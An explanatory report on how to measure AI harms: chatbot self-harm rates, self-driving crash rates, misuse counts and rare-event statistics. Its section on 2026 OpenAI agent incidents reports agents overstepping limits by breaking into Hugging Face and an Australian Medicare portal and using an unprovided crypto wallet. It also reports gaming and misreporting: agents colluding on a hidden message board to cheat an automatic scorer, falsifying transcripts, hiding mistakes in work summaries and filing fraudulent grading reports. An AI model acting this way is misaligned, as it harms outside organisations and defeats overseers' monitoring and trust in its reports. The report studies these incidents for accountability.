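The last row shows the rate of harm. Harm grew 1.7 times while exposure tripled, so the rate in 2025 was 1.7 ÷ 3, or about 0.56 times the 2024 rate. (The paper inverts the division, printing 3/1.7, but its answer of 0.55 is about right.) Chatbots became safer per conversation, but the number of conversations that went badly rose by about two thirds. Mengesha and colleagues classify the problem as "mitigating".

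Yearly totals also don't show what changed within 2025. On the same assumptions, about 30,000 conversations a week went badly in both January 2024 and December 2025, although chatbots had seven times as many American users by the later date. The number was much higher in between because use was growing quickly before the newer models arrived. Someone deciding in early 2026 whether chatbots needed urgent attention would want to know that the latest weekly figure was well below the peak.

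### How far to trust the estimate

The 2024 rate of 0.60 is the share that Mengesha and colleagues assumed would go badly. The user numbers cancel out because they appear in both harm and exposure. The fall to 0.33 comes almost entirely from OpenAI's tests of its newer models, so the rate is essentially a developer's measure of how its models behave, weighted by the number of people using chatbots each month.

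Those tests used conversations that OpenAI described as challenging. If ordinary conversations about suicide are easier to handle, the true share that went badly was lower than 60% in 2024, and the totals of 2.4 and 4 million are too high. The trend could still be correct if the newer models improved by a similar proportion on easy and hard conversations.

Other companies' chatbots may also be worse than ChatGPT. This would matter more in 2025, because ChatGPT's share of users fell from about 80% to 60% over the two years. Suppose that a third of the 2025 conversations took place on other chatbots and that these never improved. Then about 5 million conversations would have gone badly instead of 4 million, and the rate would have fallen to about 0.42, a smaller but still substantial improvement.

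An average can also hide a group at greater risk. The estimate counts a conversation between a 14-year-old and a fictional companion the same as one between an adult and ChatGPT. Most of the well-known suicide cases involve teenagers, who are especially fond of chatbots that play a character. These chatbots tend to agree with the user, which is dangerous when the user is suicidal.

Mengesha and colleagues express their uncertainty by simulation. They allow each harm estimate to be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. The 4 million conversations that went badly in 2025 could thus plausibly be anything from 2 to 8 million. A computer draws many sets of values from these ranges and classifies each set. The final weights are:

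- Mitigating: 58.6%
- Unclassifiable: 31.6%
- Escalating: 9.8%

The first figure is a more cautious measure than the probability that chatbots became safer per conversation. With these inputs, the rate falls in about 82% of the draws and rises in about 14%. The method counts only the difference, about 68%, as evidence for any category and labels the rest unclassifiable. It then divides the 68% between mitigating and escalating in proportion to the draws.

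The ranges are rough guesses. The simulation also draws harm and exposure independently, although Mengesha and colleagues calculated one from the other. If they overestimated the number of users, both estimates would be too high and the rate would barely change. Varying the share of bad responses would test the conclusion better, because most of the uncertainty about the rate comes from that share.

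### A bad response is not an injury

The 4 million "harms" are conversations in which a chatbot responded badly. Some users may have hurt themselves, some may have felt worse for a while, and many may have ignored the response or found help elsewhere. Nobody knows how many belong to each group. In safety-framework terms, the count is a behaviour measure, not an outcome measure, though it is more informative than a laboratory test because it comes from real use.

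Far fewer injuries have been recorded. For 2024, Mengesha and colleagues found two matching cases in the AI Incident Database, both suicides. For 2025, they found 12 matching entries, but only six described individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts. The others covered safety tests or were general reports, including one about OpenAI's own estimate. A language model that read the entries still estimated between 10,014 and 110,025 harms in 2025, because two of the general reports described problems affecting many people.

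The true number of injuries lies between the handful recorded in the databases and the millions of conversations, and this evidence can't narrow the range much. Even a complete list of deaths would not show how many people would have died without a chatbot, or how many people chatbots talked out of suicide. Mengesha and colleagues accept that a full analysis would have to subtract the harm that AI prevented.

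### Self-driving cars have better data

Self-driving car crashes are the best example of harm that people can count and divide by exposure. American regulators require companies to report a crash if the automated system was on within 30 seconds of it and it caused certain kinds of damage or injury. Companies also know how far their cars have driven, which gives the measure of exposure. Santoro considers this the one area of AI where the denominator problem largely doesn't exist.

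The public figures are less tidy than that. Mengesha and colleagues found 537 reported crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, mostly involving property damage. But the industry association publishes mileage only about once a year, so they had to estimate 57 million miles for 2024 and 187 million for 2025. The rates are

537 ÷ 57 ≈ 9.4 crashes per million miles in 2024

1,021 ÷ 187 ≈ 5.5 crashes per million miles in 2025.

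The number of crashes nearly doubled, while the crash rate fell by about 40%. The simulation assigns 91% to mitigating, compared with 58.6% for chatbots, mainly because the crash count comes from official filings.

Mengesha and colleagues estimated the industry's 2025 mileage from that of Waymo, the largest operator, whose cars passed 100 million driverless miles in July 2025 and 200 million in February 2026. They scaled up Waymo's miles using the average of two estimates of its share of the industry, 49% and 68%. Using either estimate alone would put the 2025 rate between about 4.4 and 7.5 crashes per million miles, still below the 2024 rate.

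Waymo accounts for 68% of the crash reports and 49% of the miles. It drives mainly in busy cities, where any driver has more minor collisions per mile than on an empty motorway, so the difference doesn't prove that its cars are more likely to crash than its competitors' cars on the same roads. A fair comparison with human drivers also has to use data from similar roads.

In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo compared the company's driverless cars, up to January 2025, with human drivers in the same places and on the same types of road. Waymo's cars had significantly lower rates of crashes with any injury, with a serious injury, and with an airbag deployment. The biggest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions, with 96% fewer crashes that injured someone (confidence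 interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer that set off an airbag (76% to 98%).

This is a full outcome measure because it counts injured people, divides by miles driven, and compares the rate with that of human drivers. The main reasons for caution are that the researchers work for Waymo and that the company supplied its own mileage, though the crash reports come from a public federal record. The figures for human drivers are less certain because people don't report every minor crash to the police, so researchers have to estimate how many are missing.

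The mileage is also too low to estimate death rates with much confidence. Americans have a little more than one road death for every 100 million miles, so at that rate even Waymo's 200 million miles would include only two or three. A crash rate also leaves out other kinds of harm. Atherton lists a Waymo car that reportedly blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, which could have led to a death without a collision. A database of individual cases can reveal a kind of harm that nobody had thought to include in the rate.

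### Companies count the misuse they catch

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also publish reports about people who misuse their models for hacking, fraud or propaganda. These companies can see activity that never reaches the news. For example, Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches uses Anthropic's records of 793 "threat actors" that the company confirmed had broken its rules between March 2025 and February 2026, according to a summary by Mengesha and colleagues. Half of them sought help with about 15 or more attack techniques, and a few with 40 to 50.

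These details help defenders understand how attackers use AI, but the 793 are only those Anthropic caught. The count excludes people who escaped notice or ran a model on their own computer, and it doesn't show how many of the 793 harmed anyone.

Better detection can therefore make misuse appear to grow, while a careless company that catches nobody would report no misuse. Suppose 1,000 people misuse a model in one year and the company catches 20% of them, or 200. The next year 800 people misuse it, but better monitoring lets the company catch half, or 400. The company reports twice as many cases, even though misuse has fallen by a fifth.

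Epidemiologists also miss cases when they count a disease, and they sometimes estimate how many by comparing two lists. If one team finds 200 misusers, another finds 150, and 60 names appear on both lists, the first team caught 60 of the second team's 150, or 40%. If it also caught 40% of all misusers, the total is about 200 ÷ 0.4 = 500. This works only if the teams search independently. Two teams at the same company would probably look for the same warning signs, so too many names would overlap and the estimate would be too low. But even a rough estimate of the share caught would make one year's report easier to compare with the next.

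### Where the method gives no answer

The rate of deliberate attacks is hard to measure because attackers hide, and many failed attempts leave no public record. Mengesha and colleagues tried to find out whether AI-assisted cyberattacks on large financial companies were becoming more damaging. Verizon's reports record 117 data breaches at such companies in the year to October 2024 and 50 in the following year. Breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300, and Verizon didn't know the size of the company in most of them, so the number at large companies may not have fallen. The organisations that supply Verizon's data also change from year to year.

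The reports don't separate attacks that used AI from those that didn't. Mengesha and colleagues decided that nearly all sophisticated attackers now use AI for something. That is plausible, but it makes asking about AI-enabled attacks almost the same as asking about cyberattacks in general. They couldn't estimate the number of attempted attacks and rated the problem unclassifiable.

They reached the same result for deepfake investment scams. Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025, and reported losses rose from $6.57 billion to $8.65 billion. About 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI. Many victims can't tell whether a video was fake, and older surveys suggest that only about 4.8% of fraud victims report to an official body or consumer organisation, so the true number could be some 20 times higher.

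The number of scam attempts is even less certain. Security companies report increases of four to fourteen times, for different kinds of deepfake and different periods. Mengesha and colleagues suspect that attempts are growing faster than losses, perhaps because people are learning to recognise the scams. But they had no reliable figure for either trend, so they declined to make a classification. That was better than choosing whichever figures gave an answer, and it shows what data investigators would need to collect.

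### What data would give a rate

The missing information differs from one kind of harm to another, and a news database can supply very little of it:

| Harm | Cases to count | Opportunities to count | Possible source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm involving chatbots | Injuries and deaths | Conversations about self-harm, by age | Hospitals, coroners and chatbot companies |
| Deepfake scams | People who lost money | People who received a scam attempt | Surveys of the public |
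| AI-assisted cyberattacks | Breaches in which attackers used AI | All attempts, including failed ones | Companies that report to a regulator |
| Unfair hiring decisions | Applicants wrongly rejected | Decisions that AI influenced | Employers and software companies |
| Medical errors | Patients harmed | Decisions made with AI advice | Hospital records |

Surveys are probably the easiest improvement. By asking a random sample of people whether they have received a deepfake scam and whether they lost money, researchers can estimate the share of recipients who lost money, including those who never went to the police. People will still fail to notice some fakes, but the error should be fairly stable if researchers repeat the survey in the same way each year.

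Hospitals would have to decide what counts as an opportunity for harm. Suppose ten patients suffer harm in a hospital where AI produces a million predictions, doctors make 50,000 decisions with its advice, and 10,000 patients have some contact with it. The rate is ten per million predictions, 0.2 per thousand decisions or one per thousand patients. Santoro suggests that hospitals could calculate the rate per decision if electronic health records marked the decisions in which AI gave advice, but most records don't yet do this. Santoro also wants separate rates by race, sex and insurance status, since a tool that is safe on average could still be dangerous for one group.

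Laws that require companies to report incidents may help count cases of harm, but Mengesha and colleagues expect current and forthcoming rules to add little public data. Data on exposure would still be missing, though chatbot companies already hold much of it. They could review a random sample of conversations every month and publish how many concerned self-harm, how the model responded, and how the results differed by age. OpenAI's figures from October 2025 were a start, but as of May 2026 Google had not published the equivalent for Gemini, the second most popular chatbot.

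## What did the AI agent incidents of 2026 show about procedures and harm?

In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training or testing broke into the computer systems of outside organisations. An agent is a model that uses software tools to work through a long task on its own. OpenAI had a published safety framework at the time, and the most serious intrusion happened during a documented evaluation. We can therefore compare the work the company did with the harm that followed.

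### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. Two of the models took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, which runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells, and the other was a research prototype that it never intended to release. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it relied on a closed environment to contain them. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

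| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| May | During training runs, agents leave messages for each other and reach the internet without permission. An OpenAI team notices some of this around 26 May. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace the activity to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call team advises that the run need not stop. |
| 5 July | After another alert, staff find that agents have taken over an internal software service. They shut it down and begin repairs. |
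| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has contained an attack by an AI agent. It doesn't know whose agent it was. |
| 19–20 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads staff to the connection, and OpenAI tells Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public. |

The agents copied four private code repositories, some private data and the credentials for several Hugging Face systems. They also gained administrator-level access to part of the company's infrastructure and misused accounts on other services. Nobody was physically hurt, but this was realised harm, and agents with that much access could have done far more damage.

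*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), conducted for METR with help from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be looking mainly for information about how the test's automatic scoring worked. They expected the scorer to check how they had obtained their answers. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

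### What the precautions missed

It is still unclear whether OpenAI followed its own framework. Neither investigation was meant to determine which parts of the Preparedness Framework applied to these internal tests, or whether staff complied with them. OpenAI focused on technical lessons and is reviewing its response procedures separately. It also set the scope of the outside investigation, which excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems and the company's handling of the affair.

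The two accounts do show which precautions OpenAI took in practice:

| Precaution | Did OpenAI take it? | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Test how well the models can hack | Yes | Whether they would confine their hacking to the test |
| Keep the agents in a closed environment | Yes | Flaws that nobody had discovered |
| Monitor for suspicious activity | Yes, and it produced several alerts | The attack on Hugging Face while it was happening |
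| Investigate the alerts | Yes | How much the agents' cooperation mattered |
| Make repairs before resuming tests | Yes, within two days | A separate flaw |

An auditor with this list could have marked every item complete on 7 July, four days before the break-in began. The weakest point was human judgement, which a checklist records poorly. The on-call team investigated the June alert and decided to let the test continue. When the tests resumed, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't understand the significance of the message board. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

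The evaluation also contributed to the problem. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI considers them a significant reason that agents started looking for a way out. A procedure meant to reduce risk therefore created a risk of its own. A framework that requires more tests of dangerous abilities will create more occasions for this kind of accident unless the company also makes the tests safer.

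For the same reason, we can infer little from the break-in about how often a paying customer's agent would do the same. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and controls it uses in its products could reduce models' tendency to attack systems outside the task by a factor of more than 100.

### An agent in a Medicare portal

A few weeks before the Hugging Face attack, an OpenAI agent broke into a website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then got into Medicare's statistics portal in the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, and retrieved public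 and non-public files.

The Medicare web portal that an OpenAI agent hacked holds aggregate statistics for researchers and is separate from the main Medicare system. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, describing the impact as "relatively minor". The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, was angrier about how long OpenAI had taken to tell the government.

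The documents show that OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, up to 54 days after it happened. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, 29 days later, on 10 September, by emailing a mailbox for security tips from the public. Staff found the email about a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after it arrived. The government caused some of the delay, but up to 83 of the 92 days between the breach and the prime minister's office hearing of it passed before OpenAI had told anyone in Australia.

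Hugging Face caught its intruder itself, whereas Services Australia learned about the Medicare breach from OpenAI. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began a review of what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" and found the Medicare breach. Without that review, the breach might never have come to light. A count of known AI incidents in July would have missed it.

### Nineteen cases, or more than eighty

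In September, OpenAI introduced a regular process for publishing cases in which its models acted without authorisation. Any employee can flag a case, but technical staff decide whether to publish it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. The company had published 19 cases by 16 October, most from May or June.

*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes the most recently disclosed incidents, all from June. OpenAI did not learn of three of them until August or September, and it rated two of the four as critical. In one of the critical incidents, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had denied it access. In the other, a model searching for public data ended up changing live systems. In a third incident, a model paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it.

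Other cases on the list seem to have affected nobody outside OpenAI. For example, some models rewrote summaries of their work to hide mistakes, and a model that OpenAI uses to grade others tried to submit fraudulent reports. The list therefore mainly records bad behaviour. Some of that behaviour caused harm, but counting the entries doesn't show how much.

In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, gave a much larger number in a lawsuit, calling the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI had told Bonta's office it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These incidents were not all confirmed cyberattacks. The gap between 19 and 80 also doesn't prove that OpenAI hid 61 incidents. The two counts may use different definitions, and Global News'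 *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* reports that the company described its first set of disclosures as incomplete.

Neither number can be converted into a rate of harm. The Hugging Face attack counts as one incident, although about 700 agents took part. The investigators say that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in those tests. If it launched 20,000, about 3.5% joined the attack, and if it launched 90,000, about 0.8% did. Either percentage is a better measure of the danger of those tests than the count of one incident, but neither applies to tests with different tasks or stronger safeguards.

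The dates on the list also can't show whether OpenAI has become faster at catching problems. The newest case happened on 6 October and was public within ten days, while many of the June cases took months to find. But a case from early October could only be on a list in mid-October if OpenAI had found it quickly, and any slower discoveries from the same week would still be missing. Detection may have improved, since OpenAI says that it now monitors all of its evaluations and much more of its training. To show this, OpenAI would have to wait several months and then compare how long it took to find the cases from each period.

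### Which incidents must a company report?

None of this came out because a safety law required it. California's SB 53 requires developers to tell the state about "critical safety incidents", but Jonathan Snow, a senior official in the state's emergency services office, told a hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold", as Mission Local reported. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

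| Incident under SB 53 | Does the Hugging Face attack qualify? |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), and a person dies or is injured | No, nobody was injured |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | No, the damage was far below the law's scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in losses |
| The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured | No. OpenAI lost control, but nobody was injured |
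| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe | Doubtful |

LawAI, a legal research institute, also concludes that the first three don't apply and doubts that the attack meets every part of the fourth. The agents certainly attempted deception, and Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. But OpenAI says the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer, and it reports little evidence that they tried to mislead human reviewers. ExploitGym was designed to provoke hacking, not deception, so the exception for tests may not help OpenAI much. It is harder to determine whether the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and the law doesn't specify how to measure that.

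Three of the four categories depend on actual injury or catastrophic damage. SB 53 therefore requires something close to an outcome measure, but its threshold is so high that the state may collect almost no data. The Medicare breach would fall even further below that threshold. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments for models used internally. These summaries are confidential, so the public can't tell whether OpenAI's mentioned the warnings in May and June.

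New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 were not in force in July. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* describes them as similar to California's law, so a break-in that injures nobody would probably raise the same doubts under them. New York requires incidents to be reported within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, but only if they meet the law's definition.

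The EU's rules are broader. Under the AI Act, an incident is serious if it leads to death or serious damage to health, severe disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, which companies should report within five days. That category fits the Hugging Face attack much better. But the Act exempts research and testing on models that are not yet on the market, which may cover the prototype that did most of the damage, since OpenAI never meant to sell it. OpenAI would have more trouble claiming the exemption for GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part.

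### What California may change

SB 53's supporters wanted it to produce evidence, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the law as a way to learn about AI risks before legislators commit to stricter rules. By that standard, the law's reporting threshold is a serious defect because it excluded the year's most discussed AI accident. The report recommends ensuring that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

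In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to propose ways to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents". The recommendations followed on 18 November. According to the governor's summary in Random Lengths News, they would:

- expand the incidents that companies have to report;
- have the state set baseline safety standards, in place of the companies;
- require independent testing during training and development as well as before release;
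- require companies to have verified plans for containing and shutting down their models;
- let the state order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to design its own successors.

These are proposals, and the summary doesn't say exactly where the new reporting threshold would be. A rule that covered loss of control without injury would give the state a record of how models behave even when nobody is harmed. That record would measure behaviour more than outcomes, but it would have included the Hugging Face incident.

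OpenAI has also asked for changes. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants California to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face attack would clearly meet this definition, but the Medicare breach might not, because lawyers could argue over whether aggregate statistics and file names are confidential.

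Bonta's lawsuit, filed on 16 November, relies on California's existing general rules against unfair competition and public nuisance. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it develops models and tested them without adequate safeguards. The state wants court orders changing OpenAI's practices, the return of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 for each proven violation. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replied that the state seems to be singling it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

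### Did the procedures fail or work?

The precautions did not prevent the break-in, and monitoring did not reveal it in time for staff to stop it. The case that procedures worked therefore depends on what OpenAI did afterwards. It stopped all work with the prototype, let outsiders read more than a thousand transcripts, searched its old records and published unflattering findings. It might also have found the Hugging Face connection without an announcement from Hugging Face, since OpenAI staff came across Hugging Face's credentials while investigating the attack on their own systems.

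But Global News, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI knew its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring and chose not to disclose it. The company later said the episode wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. It acknowledged some other intrusions only after outsiders made them public. OpenAI also had the right to remove non-public information from the outside investigators' report. The investigators say that, apart from the removals noted in the report, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

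Investigation and disclosure therefore did work, though mostly after July and often late. They didn't undo the intrusions, but they helped the Australian government secure a website it didn't know was vulnerable and gave legislators evidence SB 53 had not produced.

Critics who punish every disclosure could discourage companies from making more. OpenAI searched its records and told Bonta's office about more than 80 losses of control, and Bonta then cited that number against the company. As with companies' reports of misuse, a competitor that had never searched would have looked safer. Wijk and colleagues admit in a footnote that fear of discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

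In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta argues that nobody knows the true extent of the problem because OpenAI has not been open enough. OpenAI could be more open than a competitor and still disclose too little. Compulsory reporting would reduce the disadvantage of being candid, since every developer would have to disclose the same kinds of incident. But without compulsory monitoring as well, the companies that looked least for incidents would still report the fewest.

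### Why these cases don't give an average

It is tempting to conclude that OpenAI had a framework, the framework didn't stop the attack, and so frameworks don't work. A simple example shows why this doesn't follow. Suppose that each of five leading developers would have a 40% chance of a serious break-in during a year without a framework, and that frameworks cut this to 20%. If the companies' risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them has a break-in is

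1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.92 without frameworks

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67 with them.

In this invented case, frameworks halve the risk at every company, but there is still a two in three chance of a break-in at one or more of them. A single break-in is therefore only slight evidence against the frameworks. Likewise, a year without a break-in at one company would be only slight evidence that its framework worked.

Estimating the effect of frameworks would require a good comparison group, which is hard to find. Companies without frameworks often have less capable models, which are less able to break into systems, and may also monitor them less closely. Comparing OpenAI with its own past doesn't help much either, because the models it had before its first framework could not have carried out an attack like this. Engadget notes that Anthropic's models also got out of a test environment and entered three outside organisations.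 This makes the problem look less specific to OpenAI, but it doesn't provide a comparison group because Anthropic also has a framework.

A detailed investigation of one case can still show how a procedure failed and whether the repair is likely to work. For instance, OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded the prototype for cheating. Better containment alone would not remove that cause. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to trace such behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the company's planned fixes address the cause, which METR thinks could take weeks or months. Its team had six days on site at OpenAI, and assessing the company's planned fixes was outside its remit.

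## How can anyone measure a harm that never occurs?

If a year passes without any of the catastrophes that safety frameworks exist to prevent, the safeguards may have stopped one. It is also possible that nobody attempted an attack, or that every attempt would have failed anyway. To tell these possibilities apart, we would need to know what would have happened without the safeguards. Also, if catastrophes are rare, most years will pass without one even when the safeguards do nothing.

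*Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a plan to follow 1,250 patients who took a painkiller. The sample was large because the researchers were looking for a rare harm. If no patient developed liver trouble, they could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 2.4 per 1,000. But they expected about 16 patients to develop liver trouble even without the drug, so they added a comparison group of similar size to estimate what would have happened without it. AI safety frameworks can't be tested this way, because nobody can rerun 2026 without them.

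### The rule of three

Statisticians have a simple way to work out how much a clean record can rule out. Suppose that a disaster has probability p in each trial and that the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a disaster is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

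When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

If no harm occurs in n cases, the 95% upper limit for its true rate is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher than this, such a clean record would occur less than 5% of the time. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this formula to surgeons, some of whom were claiming that their operations had no deaths or complications. It works well when n is above 30.

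For AI, we could count one developer working for one year as a trial. After 100 disaster-free developer-years, the upper limit is 3 ÷ 100, or 3% a year for each developer. Five leading developers accumulate only 15 developer-years in three years, for which the exact formula gives a limit of about 18%. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, we would need about 30,000 disaster-free developer-years, which would take twelve developers 2,500 years.

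These figures are upper limits, and the true rate could be far lower. Counting conversations instead of years doesn't lower them. If developers handle a billion conversations in a year without a disaster, the limit is three disasters per billion conversations, which at that volume is still three a year.

The same arithmetic applies to tests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated that a model which gives no harmful responses to 520 test prompts could still give them at a rate of 0.57%, or about one in 174. If the rate were 1 in 10,000, evaluators would need nearly 30,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful response. If it were 1%, they would need only 299. Kaur thinks critics go too far when they call safety benchmarks almost worthless, because ordinary benchmarks are large enough to detect common failures, though far too small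 to detect very rare ones.

A set of 520 prompts usually provides less information than 520 independent trials because many prompts are variations on each other. If they come in families of 25, with results only slightly correlated (0.1) within each family, they contain about as much information as 153 independent prompts. Real users may also ask quite different things from testers. Without some reason to think the two sets of requests are alike, a test that finds no harm puts no upper limit on how often the model causes harm in use.

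A small sample can miss even events that researchers have arranged. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes an experiment in which a software tool failed at random, at rates set by the researchers. At the three lowest rates, from 1 in 1,000 down to 1 in 10,000, no failure occurred in any of 90 series of up to 50 trials. On a graph, failures would have appeared to stop affecting the model's behaviour, but only because none had occurred.

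The rule also assumes that someone would have noticed any disaster or harmful response. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm, as well as how many patients it followed and for how long. A mass-casualty attack would be hard to miss, but investigators might not discover that the attackers had used AI.

### What if the danger is changing?

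People who doubt warnings about rare disasters often say that if a disaster were likely, it would have happened by now. An article on cyber security from USENIX (2015) describes a sceptic who thinks each quiet day makes a major attack less likely ever to come. This is partly true, because if the danger is constant, each quiet day is a little more evidence that it is small.

How much a clean record should reassure someone depends on what they believed beforehand. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) recommends combining a count of zero with other relevant knowledge instead of relying on the 95% limit alone. A simple method treats the earlier belief as data. Someone who starts with a rate of one disaster in 10 developer-years, and then sees 15 clean ones, moves to 1 in 25. Someone who starts at 1 in 10,000 moves to 1 in 10,015. Both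 have updated correctly, but their estimates still differ by a factor of 400. So far, people who disagree about catastrophic risk from AI mostly disagree about the starting belief.

But the danger from AI is unlikely to stay constant, because developers keep replacing their models with more capable ones. Anthropic, for instance, no longer gives the assurance about dangerous biology that it gave for its 2025 models. The absence of such harm in 2025 is therefore weak evidence about the safety of models in 2027.

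Suppose that the rate of disasters at each of five developers doubles every year, starting at r. Over three years, the expected number of disasters is

5 × (r + 2r + 4r) = 35r.

After three years without a disaster, the rule of three sets the upper limit for this total at 3, so r is at most about 0.086. The limit for the fourth year is then 8r, or about 0.69 disasters per developer, which means roughly a 50% chance of at least one at any given developer. With a constant rate, the limit was 18%. Better safeguards could reduce the danger instead, but a record from older models and safeguards couldn't show that they had.

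### Four incidents a year

Less severe incidents are common enough to count, but small counts vary a great deal by chance. Suppose that a company expects four serious incidents a year and that nothing about its safety changes. If incidents occur independently, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of two or fewer in a year:

e⁻⁴ × (1 + 4 + 8) ≈ 0.24.

A company that introduced a useless safeguard in January would therefore have about a one in four chance of being able to announce in December that its incidents had fallen by at least half. Among ten such companies, the chance that at least one could make that announcement is about 93%.

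A useful safeguard would also be hard to recognise. If the safeguard had no effect, the company would still have no incidents in about 2% of years, and one or none in about 9%. Only a year with no incidents would therefore meet the usual 5% standard of statistical significance. If the safeguard cut the expected number from four to two, the company would still have at least one incident in about 86% of years. It would usually have to wait several years for convincing evidence, and by then it would be running different models.

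### Near misses

Since disasters are too rare to count, people measure other things in their place. Each substitute depends on an assumption that is hard to check:

| Substitute | Problem it addresses | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Near misses | Rarity | Disasters begin in the same way as near misses |
| Leading indicators | Rarity | The link between the indicator and the harm doesn't change |
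| Numerical risk models | Both, by estimation | The experts' estimates are roughly right |
| Safety cases | Both, by argument | The premises are true and nothing important is missing |
| Randomised or staggered safeguards | Counterfactual | The harm is common enough to count |

A near miss can reveal a weakness before anyone is badly hurt. The agent incidents of 2026, for example, showed that models could escape from test environments, which is one way a much worse accident could begin. Road safety researchers similarly study injuries and airbag deployments, because even Waymo's cars have driven too few miles to give a reliable death rate.

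To turn near misses into a disaster rate, we need to multiply two numbers:

near misses per year × chance that a near miss becomes a disaster.

If there are 50 near misses a year and one in 1,000 would become a disaster, we should expect a disaster every 20 years. But nobody has observed that one-in-1,000 rate. After a year with 50 near misses and no disaster, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 ÷ 50, or 6%, for the rate, which would allow up to three disasters a year. We would get the same limit from one year without a disaster, even if we didn't know about the near misses.

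Counting near misses is less useful than investigating what prevented the harm in each one. A near miss is less worrying if three independent controls would have blocked the agent from doing serious damage than if the agent stopped because it had found what it was searching for. As with companies' reports of misuse, a higher count can also mean better detection, so a company that punishes managers for high counts may receive fewer reports.

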